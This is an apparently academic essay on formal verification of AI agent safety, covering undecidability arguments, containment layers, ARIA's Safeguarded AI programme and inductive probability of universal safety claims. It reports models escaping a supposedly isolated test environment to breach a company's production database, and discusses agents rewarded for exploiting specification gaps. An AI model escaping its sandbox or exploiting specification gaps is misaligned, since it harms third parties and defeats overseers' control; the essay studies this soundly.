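These scripts exist only because somebody wrote them to defeat a checker. To see how common the problem is otherwise, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% performed the forbidden act, usually within the first six steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

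This is probably right about random programs, but it is weak evidence about scripts that people or agents write. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour he could not settle, and these may include some that misbehave very late. Programmers also delay actions on purpose. A script that deletes backups after 30 days is ordinary, and an hour-long test will not catch it deleting the wrong folder. The file agent reads text from strangers, some of whom may want it to run a harmful script that passes inspection. Pérez-Acle notes that his rates apply only to his own distribution of programs.

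### The argument that nobody can certify a general AI system

Two other preprints from 2026 draw much larger conclusions from these theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that to count as AGI, a system must be able to carry out any computation and modify itself without limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is safe. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough to reason about these systems leaves some true safety claims unproved.

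Gumbau Mezquita answers the objection that real computers are finite by using a theorem about first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

The proof turns halting into a question about finite structures. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run: M starts in the right state, each step follows from the last by M's rules, and at some step M stops. If M stops, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never stops, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A list of every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore include,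 for each program that never stops, a sentence showing that it never stops.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. He concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that a self-modifying system may turn into any of the others. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and considers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe. For such rules, under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

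In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

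### Where the inference fails

Both arguments start from the claim that no algorithm decides safety for a whole class of systems, and conclude that nobody can certify a system in that class. The conclusion doesn't follow. Any single script is either safe or unsafe, so either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct about that script. The difficulty is knowing which one, and the halting problem gives no reason to think that we can't find out for a particular script. Nobody yet knows whether the Goldbach script is safe, but a mathematician could settle the question without contradicting Turing's result.

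A system's generality does not make safety claims about it unprovable. For example, a programming language could have loops and unlimited memory but no command that can affect a file outside the workspace. Its programs could carry out any computation, including rewriting their own code, but none could delete an outside file. Checking each command in the language is enough to prove this, because whatever a program computes, it can act only through those commands.

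Some questions about a single system are undecidable. For example, if a fixed interpreter can run any program and has a delete command, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the interpreter will delete something. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably, and that may be correct in this sense. But we can still be able to prove that a system never does one particular thing even when we can't predict most of what it does.

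Trakhtenbrot's theorem has the same limitation. It rules out a complete list of the truths about all finite structures, but we can still prove many of those truths. For example, every finite queue has a last person, however long it is.

The claim about self-modification fails even for a toy system that meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. Suppose a program answers questions with whole numbers and is safe if it answers every question and never answers 0. The modification rule raises every positive even answer by 2, changes 1 to 0 and leaves all other answers alone. The rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 1. But a program that always answers 2 will always answer 4 after one modification, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that no version ever answers 0. The file agent could likewise rewrite its own code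 every night, provided that no rewrite can give it permission to delete outside files.

Agarwal's trilemma depends partly on how the verifier gets its information. The main example is a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every x outside the gap between them, so a verifier that only tries inputs may fail to tell them apart. But a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal maintains that this barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. That can't be right for a verifier that reads the weights of a ReLU network, because finding a failure is such a problem and the verifier could then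 solve it quickly.

Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Interval arithmetic certified the required property on at most 49% of the region of interest. But interval arithmetic is the loosest of the common methods, so this result is weak evidence about what other verifiers could prove.

Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision, and that only the trilemma's hardness result does. That result is that verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case if P differs from NP. Another preprint, Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), similarly claims that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which would also make the question decidable. Decidability helps little in practice, because a real agent has far too many possible states to search.

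Großmann defends worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This is a good argument against anyone who promises a verdict on every system the public submits. It does not apply to a developer who wants to certify one agent and can choose how to build it, because that developer is not promising a general guarantee.

### Designing systems so that a proof exists

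In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. Their main point is that developers can choose which systems to build. Developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems that are provably aligned by construction.

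Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and if its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle check all 2^L inputs. But an agent that runs the network in a loop may never halt. They therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They want the number of cases to be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, though even 2⁸⁰ would be too many to check for most purposes.

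A guarantee that a program always halts isn't enough to make exhaustive checking possible, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Consider a script that receives a number n and deletes the thesis if n is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It stops on every input after trying finitely many pairs of primes, yet the claim that it never deletes the thesis is again equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture. Exhaustive checking requires a limit on the length of the input as well as on the running time.

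Their more practical proposal is to filter the model's outputs through a judge function, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always halt, every output of the combined system satisfies the judge, whatever the model has learned. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge. The file agent adds another difficulty when the model outputs a script, because a judge that allows every safe script and no others would have to solve the halting problem.

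The judge can avoid this by rejecting every script that it cannot prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this kind of rejection occurs in tiny finite models of programs. The simplest rule, which admits only models that contain no forbidden action anywhere, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five, though a less crude rule would accept more.

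Alternatively, the operating system can refuse the deletion when a script attempts it, so that nobody has to predict what the script will do. *Containment Verification (2026)*, also a preprint, describes a method for proving that a layer around an AI model enforces a safety property. The proof treats the model as an oracle that may return any action, and shows that the layer enforces the property in every case. The proof therefore stays valid if the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a more capable one, as long as the layer stays the same.

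## From a proof about a program to a claim about the world

Suppose the developer puts a verified layer of this kind around the file agent to refuse any command that would delete a file outside the workspace. The user's thesis, stored outside the workspace, can still disappear even if the proof is correct.

The proof shows that no run of a mathematical model M, which describes the layer and the computer around it, violates a specification S. A claim about the user's actual computer needs three further assumptions. S must exclude everything the user would count as deleting an outside file. M must allow for everything in the layer's surroundings that could affect the outcome. The compiler, the arithmetic and the hardware must carry out the layer's code as M describes. If one of these assumptions is false, the claim may still be true, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

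### What the assumptions mean for the file agent

A specification has to settle borderline cases such as emptying a file. If S forbids only calls to the operating system's delete function, the agent can overwrite the thesis with an empty file and the layer will still meet its specification.

Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, described this kind of error in a letter published in November 1979 in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, in Communications of the ACM. A program with such an error does what its specification requires, so neither a proof nor a test against the specification can reveal it. Hill added that users notice these errors very quickly. That helps if the program prints sales reports, but the file agent's user would notice the error only after losing the thesis.

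Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, argued that a formal specification is a program, about as long as the one it describes and just as likely to contain mistakes. A verifier would then show only that two encodings agree. His argument overstates the problem for the file agent, whose specification might take ten lines while the layer takes thousands. But those ten lines depend on definitions of "delete" and "outside", and the mistake about overwriting arose in those definitions.

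The second assumption is about the environment. The layer might use a file's path to decide whether the file is outside the workspace. If the workspace contains a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location, a file whose path begins with the workspace's name may be in the user's documents folder. Or a syncing service may copy the workspace to a colleague's laptop, so that a permitted deletion in the workspace also deletes the colleague's copy. In both cases, each component works as its designers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby describe many serious accidents this way: components that each meet their requirements interact in ways nobody anticipated, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

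Test environments depend on the same kind of assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and reached its production database during a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) describes the breach as one of a series of cases in which models hacked real organisations during testing.

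The third assumption is that the compiler and processor behave as expected. A proof is usually about source code, but the computer runs a binary that a compiler makes from it. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), warns that correct source code can compile to a vulnerable binary. The processor then runs the binary, but manufacturers typically describe its instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long. People discover the ambiguities in these documents when two implementations behave differently.

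People who receive a proof also need good reason to think it is about the system in front of them, as Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of the same ARIA programme. If the developer fixes a small bug in the layer without redoing the proof, the proof is still about the old version.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of program proofs long before anyone wanted to verify AI. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. Later, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after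 a third group's proof supported the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. Confidence also depends on other mathematicians reading the proof, restating it in their own terms, generalising it and using it elsewhere. Formal verifications of programs are too long and tedious for anyone to read, so they never go through this process. De Millo and colleagues therefore thought that program verification was "bound to fail".

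Most of the first correspondents were delighted, but one, a self-described "classicist", replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, whatever a general election might decide. Harvey Abramson, who sided with the paper, asked who would verify the verifier, and whether anyone would believe the result if a verifier certified itself. The argument has lasted, and Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalled that a colleague of Harry Lewis's objected to the paper's "polemical overreach" when Lewis chose it for a collection of 46 classics of computer science.

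The charge seems fair as far as the prediction goes. A program can now check a formal proof line by line, so nobody needs to read the proof, and the part of the checker that has to be right can be small enough for many experts to read. This also answers Abramson, since the regress stops at a short program that people have examined. But that examination is a social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues described, and people must examine the specification in the same way. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over writing proofs, and wants tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

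Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness* shifted the dispute to models. A program deals with the world through a model, such as a list of the objects that can appear on a radar screen. A proof of correctness relates the program to a specification written in terms of the same model, but it doesn't relate the model to the world. Smith's best-known example is the American early-warning radar in Greenland that reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack in 1960. A proof that the system met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm, because nobody had thought of the moon.

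The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn what it will do only by observation. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a real machine will behave. Verification researchers replied, some of them furiously, that they had never claimed otherwise, because their proofs were about models.

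Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument holds for all applied mathematics. No calculation can guarantee that the steel in a bridge matches the figures in the engineer's tables, but engineers still calculate. The developer of the file agent needs to know how likely the proof's assumptions are to be false.

### Faults in and around verified systems

Some evidence comes from searches for faults in verified software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreements, which show that at least one compiler is wrong. Every conventional compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into one that computed the wrong answer, without any warning. They also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages come with a machine-checked proof,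 and found faults only in parts that the proof did not cover.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues did something similar for distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They studied systems whose developers had published proofs, and they found faults that could crash servers or return wrong results to users. The faults were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the thin layers of unverified code that connect a verified system to the operating system and the network. The researchers found none in the verified protocols.

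Both studies suggest that proofs work well for whatever they cover. We can't estimate from either study how often a proof's assumptions fail, because we would also need to count the verified systems that people searched thoroughly without finding anything wrong.

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation. Suppose a guard adds two risk scores, 0.1 and 0.2, and allows a deletion only if the total exceeds 0.3. In exact arithmetic the total is 0.3, so the guard blocks the deletion. In the standard 64-bit format the computer gets 0.30000000000000004, which is larger than its stored value for 0.3, so the guard allows the deletion. The result also depends on the order of addition. In the same format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so a proof that accounts for rounding on one chip may not hold on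 another that adds in a different order.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 how to exploit this. They took image classifiers for which a verifier had proved that no small change to a given image would alter the answer, and constructed images within the permitted changes that the classifiers, when run, classified differently. Their method looks for cases where the claim is only just true in exact arithmetic, so that a tiny rounding error is enough to make it false.

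The usual remedy is to leave a margin between the proven limit on the output and the threshold for action. The two-unit guard never outputs more than 0.5 in exact arithmetic, and the operating system allows a deletion only when the output is above 0.6. Rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ are too small to push the output past that threshold. In a large network the errors add up over millions of operations, so the developer needs either a wider margin or a verifier that accounts for rounding.

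In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles with formally verified components, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann, the components withstood the attacks. One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program is allowed to access. A component of this kind could keep the file agent inside its workspace. But verifying seL4 took a lot of work, about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code according to ARIA's call, or nearly three person-years per thousand lines.

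### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof covering all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

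The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that it over-approximate these effects where feasible, meaning that it should allow for more than can really happen. For example, the developer of the file agent doesn't need to work out what the syncing service does, because the model can assume that any deletion in a synced folder may delete files anywhere. A proof based on this model holds however the service behaves, but it succeeds only if the layer forbids all deletions in synced folders, and the user may have wanted the agent to tidy those folders. A more cautious model can therefore make the agent less useful, as can a checker that rejects every script it can't prove safe.

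Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now, and they credit the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering. The example supports the use of theory, but it shows only a low failure rate, and nobody has proved that a bridge will never fall.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in a 2023 paper subtitled *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. They hope for machines with provable limits, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

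Critics answer that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a guarantee this strong. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to check its software for internal errors, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounts for perhaps a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from about 50% to about 60%.

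The critics also argue that the worst threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anybody, we would need to predict what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell.

Defenders of the programme reply that they intend to prove something less ambitious. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a regulator, and a proof would only have to show that nobody can get round the signature check. They add that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. Conservation of energy limits how far a pendulum can ever swing, and nobody has to trace its path to prove that limit.

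This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The proof now shows that the machine makes only signed sequences, and the claim that it makes nothing harmful depends on whoever signs them. Similarly, it is feasible to prove that a layer refuses every command on a list, but this doesn't prove that the file agent never causes anyone to lose a file. A series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database server might trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe every server the agent could reach.

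Defenders of proof in this debate also suggested that engineers could write their design rules for bridges in a formal language, so that a program could check whether a design follows them. Critics objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still make it fall. I think this is the most serious problem for proofs about capable AI systems. A specification with a gap may be adequate for an agent that never looks for gaps, but fail for an agent whose training rewards it for finding any permitted way to finish the job.

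Bloomfield and Rushby, who would rather put guards around AI components, call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify what those systems do.

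Much of that plan has since been dropped. ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop the necessary machine learning. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the programme would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without it. The money went instead to tools for modelling and verification. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By mid-2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann had taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and the agency had dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks in favour of cybersecurity.

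The new work is much closer to classical verification. The £20 million call of May 2026 offers to fund three to six "blue teams" that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate "red team" that attacks it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. ARIA says it includes a red team because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and the trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. The call set a starting date of 1 September 2026. On a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites further blue teams to apply on a rolling basis and promises to announce the successful applicants in the coming months.

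The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a machine. It excludes deception of users, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so preventing all of them would still leave 60–70% of that cost.

ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not because of the critics' arguments. But the programme has moved to an area where the environment is unusually easy to model, since data arriving at a port is far simpler than a power grid or a human body.

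AI may greatly reduce the work of writing the proofs. The call cites a benchmark that gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and required a program and a proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% of those in Rust and 27% of those in Lean. Because a small checker confirms each proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so these percentages don't measure whether an AI system can work out what a user meant by "outside the workspace".

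### Turning the assumptions into a probability

A developer with a correct proof can combine their doubts about its assumptions into a single figure. Suppose they give a probability of 0.999 that the tools behave as described, 0.95 that the specification captures what the user meant, and 0.9 that the model of the environment leaves out nothing important. The claim is certainly true if all three assumptions hold. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Hence

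P(claim) ≥ 1 − (0.001 + 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.849.

The bound doesn't require the assumptions to be independent, and whether they are hardly changes the answer. If they were independent, the probability that all three hold would be 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.854. If they tended to fail together, perhaps because the same person wrote the specification and the environment model and never thought of symbolic links, the probability could be as high as 0.9.

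The cases the proof doesn't cover have a total probability of at most 0.151. The claim can still be true in those cases, because an agent that never tries to delete an outside file won't delete the thesis even if the layer has a flaw. So 0.151 is not the probability that the claim is false, nor the share of uses that end in a deletion. If all three assumptions hold with probability 0.849, and the claim is true in half of the remaining cases, the claim's probability is 0.849 + 0.5 × 0.151, or about 0.92.

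The developer can also use the calculation to decide where to spend their time. Perfect tools would raise the bound only from 0.849 to 0.850, while raising the environment figure from 0.9 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.939. That is harder than it looks, because a model of the environment usually consists of many smaller assumptions. Twenty assumptions with a probability of 0.995 each add up to a doubt of 0.1. For a bound of 0.999 on the whole claim, the doubts can total no more than 0.001, and the doubt about the tools is already that large.

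The calculation's weak point is that its figures of 0.95 and 0.9 are personal judgements. In one of the 1979 letters, a writer from the University of Nijmegen rejected the idea of attaching probabilities to proofs at all, and thought it safer to call the probability zero, "just as for any other empirical theory". That seems an odd thing to say about a compiler that has survived years of attempts to break it. ARIA's cycles could give the figures a firmer basis. Three to six teams working for ten to fifteen months would give the red team a few dozen attempts on verified software, and a record of which assumption was at fault each time an attack succeeded.

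The developer can also check some assumptions while the agent runs. Ammann proposes monitors that compare what a system observes with the mathematical model of its environment and report any mismatch. For the file agent, a monitor could look for symbolic links and syncing services before each command and stop the agent if it finds one. This would guard against two errors in the environment model, but not against errors nobody has thought of.

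## The argument that universal claims have prior probability zero

When the developer put the probability of their claim at 0.849 or more, they assumed that a claim about every use of a system can have a sizeable probability. The letter-writer from Nijmegen preferred to call the probability zero, and some philosophers' arguments support him. Popper argued that a universal claim about an infinite domain has probability zero, however much evidence supports it. Laplace's rule for learning from experience has the same consequence, although Laplace used it to show how much experience can teach us.

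### Laplace's rule

Call a use of the file agent a success if the agent deletes nothing outside its workspace. Suppose that each use succeeds with a fixed chance θ, whatever happened in the other uses, and that nobody knows θ. Laplace treated all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, the chance of n successes in a row is θⁿ, and averaging over the possible values gives

P(n successes) = ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

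Similarly, n + m successes in a row have probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m uses all succeed, after n successes and no failures:

P(next m succeed, given n successes) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell (1989) remarks in *The Rule of Succession* that this example may have brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. The general formula gives only an even chance that the sun will rise on every one of the next 1,826,213 days.

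For a file agent that has passed a million tests, the formula gives:

| Further uses | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 |
| All future uses, without end | 0 |

The last row is zero because (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) shrinks towards zero as m grows, for any fixed n, so even a trillion passes would leave it at zero. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) calls this consequence "apparently counterintuitive".

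The uniform prior is a poor description of what anyone believes about a file agent, because it gives a 50% chance that the agent will delete an outside file in the first test. But a more sensible smooth prior, with nearly all its weight on very low failure rates, also gives probability zero to the claim that the agent never deletes an outside file.

### Broad's bag of counters

Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, did the calculation without any infinity. A bag contains N counters, of which 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to N may be white, and Broad treated these N + 1 possibilities as equally likely. Someone draws n counters without putting any back, and all of them are white. The probability that all N are white is then

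(n + 1)/(N + 1).

Suppose somebody draws two counters from a bag of three and both are white. The bag must have held two or three white counters. This result was certain if it held three and had a one-in-three chance if it held two. The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now 3:1 in favour of three white counters. The probability that all three are white is therefore 3/4, which matches the formula.

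The chance that the next counter is white is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's figure and doesn't depend on the size of the bag. Zabell explains why the two results agree. If the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2, …, N successes in N trials determine the probability of every sequence of outcomes. Laplace's unknown chance and Broad's bag both make these totals equally likely, so they give the same probabilities for the first N trials. Zabell also found that two Swiss mathematicians, Prevost and L'Huilier, had published the finite rule in 1799.

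Broad thought his formula showed that laws of nature can't be established by counting cases. Far more crows will ever live than anyone has examined, so n + 1 is tiny compared with N + 1. The ratio is even smaller for the file agent. If its model has about 10^5,000,000 possible contexts and a tester tries a million at random without finding a failure, the probability that no possible context leads to a failure is about 10^−4,999,994. This is above zero, but too small to be useful to the developer.

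He had a further objection, which is that the formula assumes a fair selection, in which every counter had the same chance of being drawn. Nobody can observe next year's crows today. If observers could only ever have reached v of the N cases, Broad showed that the probability of the universal claim is at most

(n + 1)/(v + 1) × 1/(N − v + 1).

Suppose the tester runs the agent a million times before release and could not have observed any other uses. Users then run it a billion times. The first factor is 1 and the second is about one in a billion, compared with 0.001 under a fair selection. Broad's calculation is too pessimistic here because it treats the tests as no evidence about later uses. If the agent and the kind of work it does stay the same at release, the tests are clearly relevant. His worry is more justified if users connect the agent to services that the tester never tried.

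According to Zabell, people saw Broad's result as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability, and it prompted Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys to look for priors that avoid it.

### Carnap's zero

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to use logic alone to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap (1945) distinguished two ways to describe a world of N individuals. A state-description specifies which individuals have a given property, while a structure-description specifies only how many do. Carnap gave every structure-description the same probability and divided it equally among the matching state-descriptions. With three uses of the agent, there are four structure-descriptions, from zero successes to three. "All three succeed" has probability 1/4. "Exactly two succeed" also has probability 1/4, divided among three possible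 arrangements at 1/12 each.

For a single property, the calculation is the same as for Broad's bag, so a law with n favourable instances and no exceptions has probability (n + 1)/(N + 1). Carnap defined the probability in an infinite world as the limit as N grows, which is zero. In a finite world, laws that forbid more are less probable. If n and N are large, the probability is roughly (n/N)^w, where w is the number of basic kinds of individual that the law says do not exist.

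Carnap also reported a more general theorem that, in his infinite language, any sentence that mentions no particular individual has a prior probability of either 0 or 1. "The agent never deletes an outside file" gets 0, so "the agent deletes an outside file at some point" gets 1. Giving a universal claim a prior of zero therefore amounts to certainty that there is an exception somewhere, though it can look cautious. Someone who reasoned this way about falling stones would be certain, before dropping any, that one will eventually fail to fall.

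This problem persists throughout the larger family of methods that Carnap later developed. It follows from one axiom, now called the sufficientness postulate, which the logician W. E. Johnson had proposed earlier. According to the postulate, the probability of a given kind of outcome on the next trial depends only on the number of trials so far and how many of them had that outcome.

Suppose a use of the agent can end in three ways: it deletes nothing outside the workspace, it deletes an outside document, or it deletes an outside photo. After 1,000 uses without a deleted photo, the postulate gives the same chance of losing a photo next time whether all 1,000 uses were clean or 500 of them deleted documents. That is hard to believe, because anyone who gives some probability to "the agent never deletes anything outside" must think that a clean record supports this hypothesis and so makes a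 lost photo less likely. A single deleted document would refute the hypothesis, and it could no longer lower the chance of losing a photo. The postulate rules out this difference between the two records, and so rules out a positive probability for a universal claim. The zero therefore results from how Carnap chose to simplify learning, and a small change to the postulate removes it.

### Popper's argument

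Popper didn't want to repair the zero, because he thought it was correct. He gave several arguments for it in the appendices to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, sets out the main one as a numbered proof. For the file agent, its premises are:

1. **Infinite domain.** The claim covers infinitely many uses, and its probability is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n uses succeed.
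2. **Symmetry.** Every use has the same probability p of success.
3. **Independence.** Learning that some uses succeeded does not change the probability that another one will.
4. **Possible failure.** p is less than 1.

Independence and symmetry together imply that the first n uses all succeed with probability pⁿ. Since p is less than 1, pⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the universal claim has probability zero. Even if p is 0.999999, the chance of a billion successes is about 10^−434.

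The conclusion suited Popper's view of science. A bold theory rules out a great deal, so it can be false in many ways and its probability is low. Scientists want bold theories, so Popper concluded that they can't be aiming at high probability. He proposed judging a theory by its corroboration, meaning how severely people have tested it and how well it has survived. On his view, a million difficult tests could corroborate the developer's claim while its probability stayed at zero.

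Under Bayes' rule, a claim with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because zero odds multiplied by any Bayes factor are still zero. Mathematical proof does not avoid this problem. If a discovery would establish the developer's claim, the claim is at least as probable as the discovery, so anyone who gives the claim a prior of zero must also give zero probability to making that discovery. If they make it anyway, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the claim's new probability is undefined.

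### Testing the premises

The limit in the first premise is an assumption beyond the usual probability rules for finite combinations of sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* states it as a separate condition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap adopted it too. But the conclusion follows even without this assumption. "All uses succeed" entails "the first n uses succeed", so it can't be more probable. If the probability that the first n uses succeed approaches zero as n grows, the universal claim must have probability zero.

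Denying that the domain is infinite doesn't help much either. A model that reads at most a million tokens has finitely many contexts, but if all 10^5,000,000 of them were independent chances to fail, with p = 0.999999 for each, the probability of no failure would have more than 10^4,999,990 zeros after the decimal point. Finiteness makes a real difference only when the number of cases is modest. With the same p, an agent that its owner will use a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of never failing.

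The independence premise is much weaker. Carnap had already examined a measure that gives every state-description the same probability, which makes all individuals independent. On this measure, the chance that the next individual has a property is 1/2, whether all of the previous 100 had it or none did. Carnap objected that adopting such a measure would mean deciding "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

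Popper defended independence by arguing that any connection between two instances would be a factual assumption, which logic alone can't supply. That may be true, but the absence of a connection is also a factual assumption. For the file agent, that assumption is plainly false, because the same program picks the command every time. An agent that has deleted outside files in half of its last thousand uses is more dangerous than one that has deleted none, but no one could conclude this from their records if each agent's uses were independent.

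Langtry went further and argued that the premise contradicts other things Popper believed. The statement "use 1 ends in a deletion" is logically equivalent to "for every use, if it is use 1, it ends in a deletion", which has the form of a universal claim. If Popper's premises apply to universal claims in general, this one has probability zero, and by symmetry so does the corresponding statement about every other use. The probability that at least one use ends in a deletion is then zero. But Popper's original argument also gives probability zero to the claim that no use ends in a deletion. One of these two claims must be true, so they can't both have probability zero.

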